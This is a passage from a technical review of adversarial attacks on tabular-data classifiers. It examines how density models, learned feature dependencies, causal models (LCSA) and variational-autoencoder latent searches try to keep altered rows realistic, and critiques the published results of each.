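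Newer methods mostly change the density model or the setting. *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) uses flows to find changes that work for whole groups and lets the user set the threshold. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) estimates the density in a latent space and uses it to steer the search towards typical rows of the desired class. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) generates rows with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) applies density guidance when several classifiers fit the data about equally well.

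### Near misses of exact rules

The plane on which total income equals salary plus bonus has no volume, so a smooth density has to spread some probability to either side of it. Rows that narrowly break the rule therefore get almost as high a density as rows that obey it.

The impossible row with salary 50, bonus 20 and total 60 lies 5.8 units from the plane, and the nearest point on the plane has salary 46.7, bonus 16.7 and total 63.3. With Gaussian bumps of width 10, a kernel density estimate gives the impossible row 85% of the density of that valid one, so hardly any threshold would separate them. With bumps of width 1, the ratio falls below one ten-millionth. But narrow bumps leave gaps between the real rows on the plane, so L would reject many new rows whose totals are correct.

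Mahalanobis distance can detect the impossible row or miss it entirely, depending on how the tester handles the covariance matrix Σ, which has no inverse when one feature is an exact sum of others. A common workaround is to use the pseudo-inverse, but this ignores deviations perpendicular to the plane where the sum holds, so the impossible row gets the same score as the valid one. If the tester instead adds a small variance of 1 to every feature, the wrong total alone contributes 33 to the squared distance, far above the 95% cutoff of 7.81 for three features. This works only for linear rules such as sums, and would not enforce a rule that tax equals income times a rate that varies between rows.

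In the tests on six real datasets, generative models broke known rules, which shows that learned distributions can miss exact relations. A tester who knows or has mined such a relation can enforce it separately and use density only for looser patterns.

### High scores for foreign data

Density models can also give high scores to data unlike the training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that flows trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photos like those they were trained on. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihood falls as images become more complex, and that correcting for complexity made the scores much better at detecting images from other datasets.

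All of these experiments used images, so they do not show how often the same thing happens with tables. A table has no obvious counterpart to a plain background, but a row with many zeros or default values might have a similar effect.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that the mistake is to look for the highest density. With many features, the densest point can be far from the data. Suppose a table has 100 independent standardised features, each normally distributed. The density is highest for the row that is average in every feature. But almost all real rows deviate a little in many features, which puts them about 10 units from that row and makes their log-density about 50 lower.

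Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether the log-density is close to its usual value instead of merely high enough. A row or group of rows passes if

|average log p(x) + H| ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy, which equals minus the expected log-density. The test succeeded in several of the difficult image cases. It is most reliable for a group of rows, since chance variation averages out, whereas an attack usually has to justify one altered row at a time.

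In the table with 100 features, the test would reject a row with the average value for every feature, because its log-density is about seven standard deviations above the usual value. Such a row is extremely unusual but possible. The test can also accept rows that narrowly break a constraint, such as a row with a slightly wrong total, because their log-density can be ordinary.

### Rescaling a feature

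Le Lan and Dinh show that density would be an unreliable test for outliers even if the density model were perfect. A nonlinear change to a feature, such as taking its logarithm, stretches some parts of the scale more than others and can reverse the ranking of records by density. A change of units, say from euros to cents, multiplies every density by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

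Suppose a payment column has a median of 100 euros, and the natural logarithm of the amount is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The densest region holding 95% of payments runs from about 14 to 710 euros when density is measured on the logarithmic scale, and from about 3 to 519 euros when it is measured on the original scale. A payment of 5 euros is therefore an outlier only on the logarithmic scale, and one of 600 euros only on the original scale. The two scales contain the same information, and taking logarithms of amounts is a routine step in preparing data.

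Le Lan and Dinh prove that rescaling the features can put the rows in almost any order of density. With two or more features, it can swap the densities of an ordinary row and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Their examples use artificial distributions and pixels, but the proofs cover any continuous features, including those in tables. The proofs also apply to the typicality test, because one rescaling makes the density the same everywhere, which makes every row typical.

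A table that contains only categories has probabilities instead of densities, and rescaling cannot change them. But they still depend on the choice of categories. If a designer merges "widowed" with "divorced", a rare value becomes part of a more common one, and its probability may rise above the threshold.

Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in dividing the density of real rows by the density of a background distribution:

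score(x) = p(x) / p_background(x).

Rescaling multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. To test validity with this ratio, the tester has to supply a distribution of impossible rows, because the table cannot provide one.

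## Learned dependencies between features

An attack can use a density score to evaluate a finished row, but it also has to decide which values to change. If it raises a client's salary, it should raise the total income too. Several methods learn from the table how the other columns should change when one does, so the search can make the changes together. Most treat dependencies as symmetric, but the Likelihood-Constrained Structural Attack (LCSA) gives each one a direction, from cause to effect.

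### Correlated pairs

The Pearson correlation of two features runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely their values follow a straight line. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) used it to attack an intrusion detector in *Exploring data correlation between feature pairs for generating constraint-based adversarial examples*. They define four kinds of dependency between two features: strict linear, approximate linear, "addition boundary" and "zero multiplication". Judging by their names, the third limits the sum of the two features and the fourth requires their product to be zero. The attack puts the dependencies into one matrix and multiplies it, entry by entry, by the signs of the gradient, so that correlated features change together.

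Nearly all the rows from IFGSM, an iterative gradient attack similar to PGD, failed a filter based on these dependencies. With the matrix, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. But the filter checks for the same kinds of dependency that the attack preserves, so it cannot detect rows that are impossible for other reasons.

Pairwise correlations can miss the fact that one feature is the sum of two others. Salary, bonus and total income all correlate positively. If an attack raises each of them by 1, every pair moves in the same direction, but the total should have risen by 2. Pearson correlation also misses some curved relations. If y = x² and x is spread evenly around zero, the correlation is zero even though x determines y. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) compares attacks that preserve Pearson correlations with attacks that preserve distance correlations, which also capture curved relations.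 The attacks that preserved distance correlations fooled the classifier noticeably less often, as one would expect from a stricter constraint.

Correlations can also make L too strict, because they describe the whole table and a single row can go against the trend. Income tends to rise with age, but a rich 25-year-old is possible.

A correlation also does not show which feature limits the other. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) call a feature "primary" if its value restricts the values of other features. In network traffic the protocol is primary, because choosing UDP rules out TCP flags. They picked the primary features using their knowledge of networks, then let a protocol occur with another feature if at least one training row contained both. Their attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time, and about half the time when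 the attacker controlled only five random features. They concluded that constraints do not seem to make a domain robust. A year later, Sheatsley and other colleagues concluded the opposite from mined clauses.

### Groups of features in Android apps

Android app classifiers often use yes/no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission or calls a certain system function. To send text messages, an app needs both the function that sends them and the permission to do so. In *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022) learn such dependencies from a collection of apps. *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (Bostani, 2025) explains the method in detail.

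It enforces two rules. If two features have a correlation of exactly 1, an altered app must have both or neither. If the attack adds any other feature, it must also include at least one feature that usually accompanies it. An added permission that no code uses, for example, is easy to strip out before the classifier runs.

To find the usual companions, the program builds an optimum-path forest:

1. Link every pair of features and label the link with their correlation.
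2. From each set of features with correlations above 0.9, pick one at random as a prototype.
3. Score each path from a prototype to another feature by its weakest link.
4. Put each feature in the group of the prototype with the best-scoring path to it.

Suppose feature c has a correlation of 0.6 with prototype q and 0.5 with prototype p. It also has a correlation of 0.7 with feature d, which has a correlation of 0.8 with p. The weakest link on the path from p through d to c is 0.7, which is stronger than the direct link of 0.6 between q and c. Feature c therefore joins p's group, even though it is more closely correlated with q than with p. A chain of moderately strong links can thus group features that are only weakly correlated with each other.

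The rule on perfect correlations handles rare features badly. If two features occur only in the same single app, their correlation is 1, so L rejects every app that has only one of them. The rule is also symmetric, even though real requirements often aren't. For example, an app needs permission to send messages, but it can request that permission and never use it.

Across several attacks, the learned constraints detected 89.6% of adversarial examples on average. This is useful for a defender, but it could mean that L is too strict. If an attack edits real apps and the edited apps still run, their rows are possible, and L is wrong to reject them.

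The constraints also help with training. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) found that training a Windows malware detector on unrealistic examples gave it little or no protection against realistic ones. But the realistic attack took 45.3 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 for PGD. Bostani and colleagues generated examples that obey the learned constraints, without building actual apps. This made training up to 70 times faster and improved robustness by 77.9% against apps altered in ways new to the detector.

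Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, replaced the individual features with the groups. This improved robustness by up to 55% over an earlier defence, Sec-SVM.

### Value patterns for each class

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) presents A2PM, a method that records which values occur within each class. It uses two kinds of pattern and aims to keep an altered network attack looking like the same type of attack.

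An interval pattern stores the smallest and largest value of each number, m and M. To change a number, A2PM adds or subtracts

(M − m) · ε,

where ε is a random number, normally between 0.1 and 0.3, and then clips the result to the interval. A combination pattern stores every combination of categories that occurs in the class. To change categories, A2PM swaps in another stored combination, keeping any features that the user has locked, such as the protocol. The user also decides which features each pattern covers, so A2PM doesn't discover the dependencies by itself.

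For categorical features, this is the same memorisation seen with Valiant's clauses at the largest k. One class in the tests, the Heartbleed attack, had only 11 rows, so A2PM could store at most 11 combinations for it. For numerical features, L is far too loose because the interval pattern changes each value separately.

Vitorino and colleagues checked for realism by inspecting one randomly chosen connection in each of two networks. One connection was part of a Slowloris attack, which ties up a web server by holding connections open. A rival adversarial method assigned this connection to two ports at once, an error A2PM avoided. A2PM lengthened the connection from 109 to 119 seconds, raised the average gap between packets from 13.6 to 19.4 seconds, and lowered the rate from 0.0825 to 0.0429 packets per second.

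They judged the altered row valid, but no real connection could produce it because its numbers are inconsistent. In the original row, 109 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second gives nine packets, which matches the eight gaps of 13.6 seconds between them. In the altered row, the rate implies about five packets, but the gaps imply about seven.

A2PM cut the accuracy of two normally trained classifiers on this network by about 99%, but an unknown share of the rows used to calculate that figure must have the same fault. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) also relies on A2PM.

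### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of a directed graph of the features and one equation for each feature. As *TabCausal* (2026) defines it, each feature is a function of its parents and noise:

xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of xⱼ, zⱼ).

The parents are the features with an arrow pointing to xⱼ, and zⱼ stands for everything else that affects xⱼ. The graph normally has no loops, so a program can compute each feature after its parents.

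If x₂ = 2·x₁ + z₂, with an arrow from x₁ to x₂, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises x₂ by 0.2. Raising x₂ directly doesn't change x₁, because the equation for x₁ doesn't contain x₂. *TabSCM* (2026), which generates tables from such models, contrasts this kind of intervention with conditioning. An intervention replaces a feature's equation with a fixed value, while conditioning keeps the equation and only selects rows. Selecting rows with a high x₂ therefore tends to select rows with a high x₁ as well.

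### How LCSA works

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) built LCSA around these models in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*. They argue that mined rules capture only the few strongest relations and that generative models do not account for direction.

LCSA first learns ten causal models, each from a different random sample of the table. In each model, a small neural network predicts every feature from its parents. A matrix W records the arrows, with a nonzero entry in row i and column j if xᵢ is a parent of xⱼ. The program learns W and the networks together by minimising the prediction error, the total size of the entries in W, and a penalty for loops:

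h(W) = −log det(I − W∘W),

where W∘W is W with every entry squared. With two features, let a be the entry for the arrow from x₁ to x₂ and b the entry for the arrow back. The penalty is then −log(1 − a²b²). It is zero if either arrow is missing and grows without limit as a²b² approaches 1, so the program has a reason to drop one of the two arrows.

After training, each model keeps the largest 10% of the entries in W, regardless of how many real dependencies there are. For a table with four features, this would leave only about two arrows, but each synthetic graph in the experiments has at least three. Zhou and colleagues mention no other threshold for those graphs.

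The attack then changes the features in order, parents first. The change to feature j is

δⱼ = νⱼ + average of [fⱼ(new parents) − fⱼ(old parents)],

where νⱼ is the attack's own change to the feature and the average is over the ten models. If the models have learned x₂ = 2·x₁ correctly, a row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.03 becomes x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 2.23. It keeps its original deviation of 0.03 because the program adds the predicted change instead of replacing the value.

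Propagation can also help the search. Suppose x₁ has no direct effect on the classifier's loss, but each unit of x₂ raises the loss by 0.3. PGD's gradient for x₁ is zero, so PGD does not change x₁. LCSA's gradient for x₁ includes the effect through x₂, so it is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Clipping can undo the propagation. If no feature may change by more than 0.5 and x₁ rises by 0.3, x₂ can rise by only 0.5 instead of 0.6. The attack may also change x₂ directly. LCSA therefore needs a second safeguard, a score for how badly a row fits the equations. For numerical features it is

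S(x) = sum of (xⱼ − fⱼ(parents))² / (2σⱼ²),

averaged over the models, where σⱼ is the typical prediction error for feature j. Categories add a similar term, which is larger when the model considers the category unlikely. The altered row x̃ must satisfy

S(x̃) − S(x) ≤ γ.

If σ₂ is 0.1, raising x₂ by 0.2 without changing x₁ adds 0.2²/(2 × 0.01) = 2 to the score of a row that fitted perfectly. The score can also enforce sums, which correlated pairs cannot. If a network predicts total income from salary and bonus with a typical error of 1, the total alone adds 50 to the score of a row with salary 50, bonus 20 and total 60.

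The search takes 20 steps. The first four don't use γ, and the rest apply a penalty that grows for as long as the row exceeds the budget. LCSA then keeps a row only if it fools the classifier and meets the budget.

### How much the likelihood budget allows

In the main experiments, γ is the median score of the training rows, so an altered row may fit worse than the original by as much as a typical row's entire score. Because the score adds up all features, the attack can concentrate the whole increase in one of them. The phishing table has 63 features. If all were numerical with normally distributed errors, the median score would be about 31, and a single feature could end up nearly eight standard deviations from its predicted value. The strictest limit that Zhou and colleagues tested, the 10th percentile, would still allow about seven.

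This may explain why γ made little difference. On the phishing data, tightening γ from the median to the 10th percentile raised robust accuracy (the share of rows the classifier still gets right after the attack) from 10.0% to 14.5%. Reducing the maximum change allowed from 0.5 to 0.1 raised it to 48.2%.

### Results on real tables

Zhou and colleagues tested LCSA on five datasets covering phishing addresses, loans, botnet traffic, survival in intensive care, and Windows malware. They attacked five neural network architectures on each dataset under two alternative limits on the change, for 50 settings in total. With features scaled from 0 to 1, they capped either the overall length of the change or the largest change to any one feature at 0.5. The second limit lets every feature move by half its range, 15 times as far as Ben-Tov and colleagues allow before projection.

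Robust accuracy was lowest under LCSA in 45 of the 50 settings, including four ties where no attack lowered accuracy at all. On phishing addresses, LCSA cut the accuracy of one network, TabTransformer, from 93.6% to 2.1%. CAPGD, the attack by Simonetto and colleagues, cut it to 11.3%, and CaFA cut it to 17.2%. On malware, all five networks stayed above 85% accuracy.

The comparison favours LCSA because Zhou and colleagues applied LCSA's structural budget, γ, to every attack. They counted any row that exceeded γ as correctly classified, but only LCSA's search was designed to stay below γ. CaFA is designed to satisfy denial constraints and CAPGD hand-written rules, so a row from either could satisfy all of that method's rules and still count as a failed attack.

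A second test used hand-written rules that LCSA had not seen. It counted the altered rows that broke at least one of them.

| Dataset | CAPGD | LCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 25.7% | 4.1% |
| Loans | 48.9% | 22.6% |
| Botnet traffic | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| Intensive care | 34.6% | 13.1% |
| Malware | 18.7% | 7.5% |

LCSA also did better than the other five attacks on every dataset. The test used rows taken before any final projection, which puts CaFA at a disadvantage, but the results suggest that LCSA's models learned real dependencies.

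L was much too loose on the botnet data. Zhou and colleagues report elsewhere that 99.1% of LCSA's botnet rows met the structural budget. If 51.5% broke a written rule, at least half of all the rows must have met the budget and still been impossible.

Zhou and colleagues also ran their method without propagation to test whether it helps the search. On botnet traffic, robust accuracy was 93.1% without propagation, compared with 58.0% for the full method. Part of this gap arises because 26.8% of the rows produced without propagation exceeded the budget. But even if all of those rows had fooled the classifier, accuracy would have fallen only to 66.3%, so propagation did help here.

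### Results on synthetic graphs

Real tables don't come with the true equations relating their features, so Zhou and colleagues also generated four tables from known equations. Each table has four features and a different dependency graph. In the chain graph, each feature affects the next. In the collider, two features affect a third, and in the confounder, one feature affects two others. The fourth graph contains a loop. Structural error is the average squared distance between a feature's value and the value its true equation gives. The results table shows robust accuracy followed by structural error, with the overall length of the adversarial change limited to 0.5.

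| Graph | CAPGD | CaFA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 8.3% / 1.59 | 18.7% / 0.80 | 13.9% / 0.14 |
| Collider | 19.5% / 2.28 | 31.8% / 1.05 | 16.2% / 0.11 |
| Confounder | 14.8% / 2.01 | 25.3% / 0.95 | 16.7% / 0.08 |
| Loop | 18.7% / 2.15 | 29.8% / 1.47 | 15.3% / 0.64 |

LCSA kept much closer to the true equations than the other attacks, though it was again the only one designed to. Its error was largest on the graph with a loop, which its models cannot represent. Even on the chain graph, its error of 0.14 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.37 per feature, well above the noise in the real rows, which has a standard deviation of at most 0.1.

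A separate problem with the robust accuracy figures is that changing a row's features in these tables can change its correct label. In the chain table, the label is 1 if x₃ + log(x₂ + 1) is at most 1, and x₃ is x₂ + 0.5·x₁ plus noise. Without noise, a row with x₁ = 0.2 has x₂ = 0.4 and x₃ = 0.5, which gives 0.84 and a label of 1. If LCSA raises x₁ by 0.1 and propagates the change perfectly, x₂ becomes 0.6 and x₃ becomes 0.75. The total is then 1.22, so the correct label is 0. LCSA counts any prediction other than the original label as a success, so it would count a classifier that correctly answers 0 as fooled.

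### Wrong graphs

Zhou and colleagues then deliberately damaged the learned models, and gave the most detail for the confounder graph. With a small amount of noise in the equations, robust accuracy was 22.2%, and the attack weakened markedly only when the noise was more than four times as large. With 40% of the arrows missing (about one of the three), robust accuracy was 29.5%. With arrows reversed, robust accuracy stayed below 35% as the structural error rose to 9.2.

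They take this as evidence of a safety margin, since the attack does not need a perfect graph. For a tester who wants rows that could really occur, it is a warning, because an error of 9.2 is more than 100 times LCSA's normal error on this graph and over four times that of CAPGD, which did not use a causal model. The attack still fooled the classifier on most rows, so a tester could not have told from its success rate that the graph was wrong. The tester may not be able to tell from the structural budget either, because LCSA calculates that score from the same graph.

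However, the reversal test may exaggerate the damage, because Zhou and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the networks after reversing the arrows. A program that learns the wrong direction from data would at least fit its equations to that direction.

### Why a table may not settle the direction

Suppose x₁ is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and x₂ = 2·x₁ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The equation x₁ = 0.499·x₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 describes exactly the same distribution. More rows would not distinguish the two models, because both predict the same rows equally often.

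LCSA's learning method may still favour one direction because the features have different variances. A feature without parents has nothing to predict it, so its whole variance counts as prediction error. This error is 1 if x₁ has no parents and about 4 if x₂ has none, so the method favours the arrow from x₁ to x₂, leaving aside its penalty on the size of W. Recording x₁ in units a tenth as large raises its variance to 100 and reverses the preferred arrow. Scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 removes the effect of units, but the variances then depend on how the values are spread within each range, which has nothing to do with cause and effect.

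With three features, the data are sometimes enough to infer the direction of the dependencies. In a collider, where x₁ and x₂ both affect x₃, x₁ and x₂ are unrelated overall but related among rows with the same x₃. For example, if x₃ is their sum, a higher x₁ means a lower x₂ among those rows. In a chain from x₁ through x₃ to x₂, x₁ and x₂ are related overall but unrelated among rows with the same x₃. The reverse chain and a graph in which x₃ affects both features give the same pattern, so the pattern can't distinguish these three graphs. Curved relations or noise that isn't normal can provide further clues if the program makes the right assumptions about them.

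Some discovery programs therefore return a graph with arrows where the data determine the direction and plain lines where they do not. *Causal-Aware Tabular GANs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from such a graph and derives one with only arrows, which means choosing directions that the data left open. *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) propagates changes to descendants much as LCSA does, but only when the learned graph has a direction for every link, and it notes that the results can be wrong if the links are. Unlike an ordinary table of clients or web pages, its data include deliberate interventions, which can determine a direction by showing whether x₂ changes when somebody changes x₁.

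The direction of a dependency matters more for how an attacker could produce a row than for which rows are possible. The rules x₂ = 2·x₁ and x₁ = x₂/2 accept the same rows, and in the example with normal noise both graphs give every row the same density. To change a row, an applicant could get a raise, but would then also pay more tax, whether or not that helps with the loan. An applicant who forges the documents can choose the salary and the tax in either order, as long as the two figures agree.

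## Searching for adversarial examples inside a generative model

A generative model can change all the columns of a row together, without a separate equation for each. The attacker varies a code, which is a point in the model's latent space, and tests the resulting row on the classifier. L then consists of the rows the model can produce. If the model has learned the table well, rows with a higher salary also have a higher total income, and rows for clients without earlier contacts have the outcome "unknown".

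### A learned distance

An early version of this idea used codes only to measure distance. In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network f to encode each row as 4 to 20 numbers, but did not train a decoder to turn those numbers back into a row. Training moves the codes of rows with the same label closer together and the codes of rows with different labels further apart. A second, very small network predicts the label from the code. The two networks together stand in for the real target, usually a decision tree or a collection of trees, which has no gradient.

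The attack alters the row itself, adding one feature at a time to those it may change, and minimises

adversarial loss + ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖,

where x* is the altered row. The second term should keep x* consistent with the data. By their own definition, x* is consistent if its probability given the label exceeds a threshold. That probability is hard to compute, so the program only makes sure that each value is possible for its own feature. One of their examples of an inconsistent row has a year of birth later than the year of death, and it would pass because both years are possible separately. The distance term may not prevent it either, since f learns to separate labels and can ignore any relation that does not help with that. They also removed some of the strictest relations before the attack, by keeping only one feature from any group with correlations above 0.95.

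The attack fooled the stand-in network on 98.2% of loan applicants and 94.4% of intensive-care patients, changing two to four features on average. It also shifted the predicted price of 99.8% of Airbnb listings far enough to count as a success. Between 14% and 38% of the altered rows also fooled the tree models. It is not known how many of the altered rows were possible records, because Mathov and colleagues left a proper test of consistency to future work.

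### A variational autoencoder for mixed columns

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) moves the search into the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE's encoder turns rows into codes, and its decoder turns codes back into rows.

The encoder first replaces each category with a learned list of numbers and passes the numerical features through a layer of their own. It then combines everything and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code. During training, the program draws the code at random:

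z = μ + σ · ε,

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. The decoder therefore sees slightly different codes for the same row and learns to turn neighbouring codes into similar rows.

For a numerical feature, the decoder outputs a number. For a categorical feature, it outputs a probability for each category, and the finished row gets the most probable category. Categories are therefore always valid, but the decoder can give a client a fractional age, such as 34.6, where the data should have a whole number.

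Training minimises the sum of four terms:

squared error of the numbers + cross-entropy of the categories + β · KL + α · classification loss.

Cross-entropy is large when the decoder gives the true category a low probability. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal one. Each coordinate contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

which is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. This pulls all codes towards the same region and leaves fewer gaps between them. If β is too large, however, every row gets nearly the same code and the decoder cannot tell rows apart. He and colleagues set β between 0.0001 and 0.01, so the pull is weak. The last term comes from a small classifier that predicts the label from the code, which makes the code retain information about the label.

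### Shifting the code

The attack then works on one row at a time:

1. Encode the row and take the mean μ as its code z.
2. Start with a shift δ of zero.
3. Decode z + δ and run the target classifier on the resulting row.
4. Adjust δ to reduce the loss below.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until δ stops changing or 300 steps have passed.

The loss is

λ · max(score of the correct class − highest other score, 0) + ‖δ‖².

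The first part of the loss is zero once the classifier scores another class above the correct one, and the second part keeps the shift small. The attack needs gradients through both the decoder and the classifier, so He et al. attacked three differentiable classifiers: a multilayer perceptron, a soft decision tree (whose branches are probabilities) and a TabTransformer.

He and colleagues fixed the weight λ at 1, which can stop the search too early. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 and each unit of shift reduces the lead by 1. The loss is smallest at a shift of 0.5, where the lead is still 0.5, although a shift of just over one unit would have fooled the classifier. The loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's image attack, which can search for a suitable weight. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of standard attacks on 11 tables, allows ten rounds of this search. In He and colleagues'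 main results, the attack fooled the multilayer perceptron on 51% of the adult (census) rows. In a separate test with λ still at 1, it reached 67%, apparently because of a different learning rate. Some of the failures therefore come from the search and don't show that the latent space lacks adversarial examples.

### Errors from encoding and decoding

A VAE changes the row even when δ is zero, because the decoder reproduces the original only approximately. The table shows how close the reproductions were. The last column is the root mean squared error, in standard deviations of a feature.

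| Dataset | Rows | Categories reproduced | Typical error in a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 98.6% | 0.18 |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 95.5% | 0.39 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 73.9% | 0.47 |
| Electricity prices | 45,312 | 99.9% | 0.26 |
| Handwritten digits | 10,992 | none in table | 0.24 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 99.99% | 0.17 |

The German credit data have 11 categorical features, so the decoder gets almost three categories wrong per applicant on average, even before any attack. If the errors are independent, fewer than 4% of applicants keep all 11 original categories. The phishing decoder is much more accurate, but it still gets an average of 1.3 of 29 categorical features wrong per page.

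Small numerical errors are enough to break exact relations. If total income in the income table has a standard deviation of 20, even the adult data's error of 0.18 would be about 3.5 units. A row with salary 50, bonus 20 and total 70 might then come back as 51, 19 and 73, so the total would no longer equal salary plus bonus.

Some reconstructed rows may also fool the classifier without any perturbation and be wrongly counted as successful attacks. Decoding every row with δ held at zero would show how often this happens. He and colleagues trained new classifiers on reconstructed rows and found that accuracy fell by at most about four percentage points. Their test doesn't measure how often reconstruction alone fools the classifier under attack, which, unlike a new classifier, cannot adapt to the decoder's errors.

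Reconstruction error may also explain why He and colleagues could not limit the number of changed features. On the adult data, the attack changed an average of 4.66 of the 12 features. Four of the 12 are numerical, and a decoder rarely reproduces a number exactly. If any difference counts as a change, those four account for most of the total regardless of the attack. Adding penalties for changed features left the average between 4.4 and 4.9, and the strongest version of one penalty cut the success rate from 51% to 29%. He and colleagues attribute this to each coordinate of the code affecting several features at once. They also tried restoring features one by one after the attack, which helped in only one combination of dataset and classifier. The search stops just past the classifier's boundary, so restoring almost any useful change could move the row back across it.

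For numerical features, the program could avoid most of the reconstruction error by decoding both z and z + δ and adding only the difference to the original row, much as LCSA adds a predicted change and keeps the row's own deviation. If δ were zero, the numbers would not change.

### Codes that decode to impossible rows

He et al. write that the KL term provides a "probabilistic guarantee" that decoded rows stay on the data manifold. But a decoder returns a row for every code, including codes unlike any in its training. The attack's loss penalizes large shifts but doesn't rule them out, and even a small shift can produce an impossible row.

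Suppose again that the data describe bank clients, and that the code has only one coordinate. Clients with no earlier contacts have codes around −2, and clients contacted once, successfully, have codes around 2. Between the two groups, the decoded number of contacts rises gradually from 0 to 1 and rounds to 1 once the code reaches 0. The most probable outcome switches from "unknown" to "success" at a different code, say −0.4. Every code between −0.4 and 0 then decodes to a client with no earlier contacts and a successful previous campaign, which is impossible.

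Suppose the classifier relies on the outcome. The attack starts at −2 and minimises the shift, so it stops just past −0.4, where the row is impossible. A shift to 2 would give a possible client, but its penalty is far larger.

The classification loss may widen such gaps. On the phishing data, He and colleagues show that codes for phishing and legitimate pages overlap without this loss and form separate clusters with it. An attack often has to leave one cluster to change the prediction, and the decoder was trained on few real codes just outside that cluster. If the attack reaches the other cluster, the new row may be possible, but its correct label may also have changed.

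### Six datasets and three classifiers

He and colleagues compared their attack with PGD and its single-step relative, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), both of which change the row directly. Both could move each feature by up to 0.5, which He and colleagues describe as half its range. They also compared it with two attacks that use the same VAE. One runs PGD on the code, and the other, DeltaZ, multiplies the coordinates of the code and works only with two classes.

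They score attacks by an in-distribution success rate:

share of rows misclassified × (1 − share of rows that are outliers).

An outlier is a row whose code lies too far from the average code in Mahalanobis distance. The rates for the multilayer perceptron were as follows.

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | PGD on the code | DeltaZ | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.8% | 20.8% | 12.2% | 50.0% | 42.6% |
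| Phishing | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| German credit | 21.7% | 70.4% | 16.8% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| Electricity prices | 59.6% | 62.6% | 66.4% | 64.6% | 77.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 77.0% | 85.0% | 61.8% | – | 85.8% |
| Forest cover | 0% | 0% | 45.7% | – | 56.7% |

Across all three classifiers, the new attack had the highest rate in 11 of 18 settings, ordinary PGD in four and DeltaZ in three. The largest differences were on the phishing and forest data, where the test marked nearly all rows from FGSM and PGD as outliers. On electricity prices and handwritten digits, it marked at most 0.5% of the direct attacks' rows as outliers, compared with 2.2% to 8.6% for the new attack. The new attack still had the highest rate in most of these settings because it fooled the classifier more often.

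On German credit, by contrast, no latent attack fooled any of the three classifiers on more than 18.1% of the rows (roughly 27 of 150), while FGSM and PGD fooled them on 88% to 100%. He et al. attribute the latent attacks' low success rate to the size of the dataset, since 1,000 rows are too few to train a good VAE. Testing with latent attacks alone would have made the classifiers look much more robust than they were.

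The decoder gets almost three categories wrong per applicant, yet it rarely fools the classifier. One plausible reason is that the classification loss keeps the label in the code, so a poor decoder returns something close to a typical applicant with the same label, and typical applicants are easy to classify. L would then be too strict, because it lacks the unusual applicants that might fool the classifier. It can still be too loose, because the decoder can output categories that don't fit together.

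The in-distribution success rate multiplies the share of rows that fool the classifier by the share that pass the outlier test. This product equals the share that do both only if the two events are independent, and counting those rows directly would have been just as easy. On the adult data, PGD on the code fooled the multilayer perceptron on 59.2% of rows, and 79.4% of its rows were outliers. The formula gives 12.2%, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 20.6%. Rows that move further are probably more likely both to fool the classifier and to be outliers, in which case the formula overstates the rate.

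### A test in the attacker's own latent space

The more serious problem is that, for a latent attack, the outlier test scores the code z + δ, not the decoded row, so it cannot detect the decoder's errors. On German credit, the test flagged none of the new attack's rows against the multilayer perceptron as outliers, although the decoder gets a quarter of the categories wrong.

The test also resembles the attack's objective. The attack keeps ‖δ‖² small, and a code that starts among the training codes and moves only a little usually stays among them. A low outlier rate therefore mainly confirms that the search kept ‖δ‖² small.

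Rows from FGSM and PGD have no shifted code, so the program presumably encodes them first. But the encoder compresses the 86 features of the phishing data into 16 numbers, and many different rows can share a code. If an encoder for the income table drops the total and keeps only salary and bonus, the impossible row with a total of 60 has the same code as the correct row with a total of 70. Zhou and colleagues criticize standard attacks for the same kind of mismatch, calling their rows statistically likely but semantically inconsistent.

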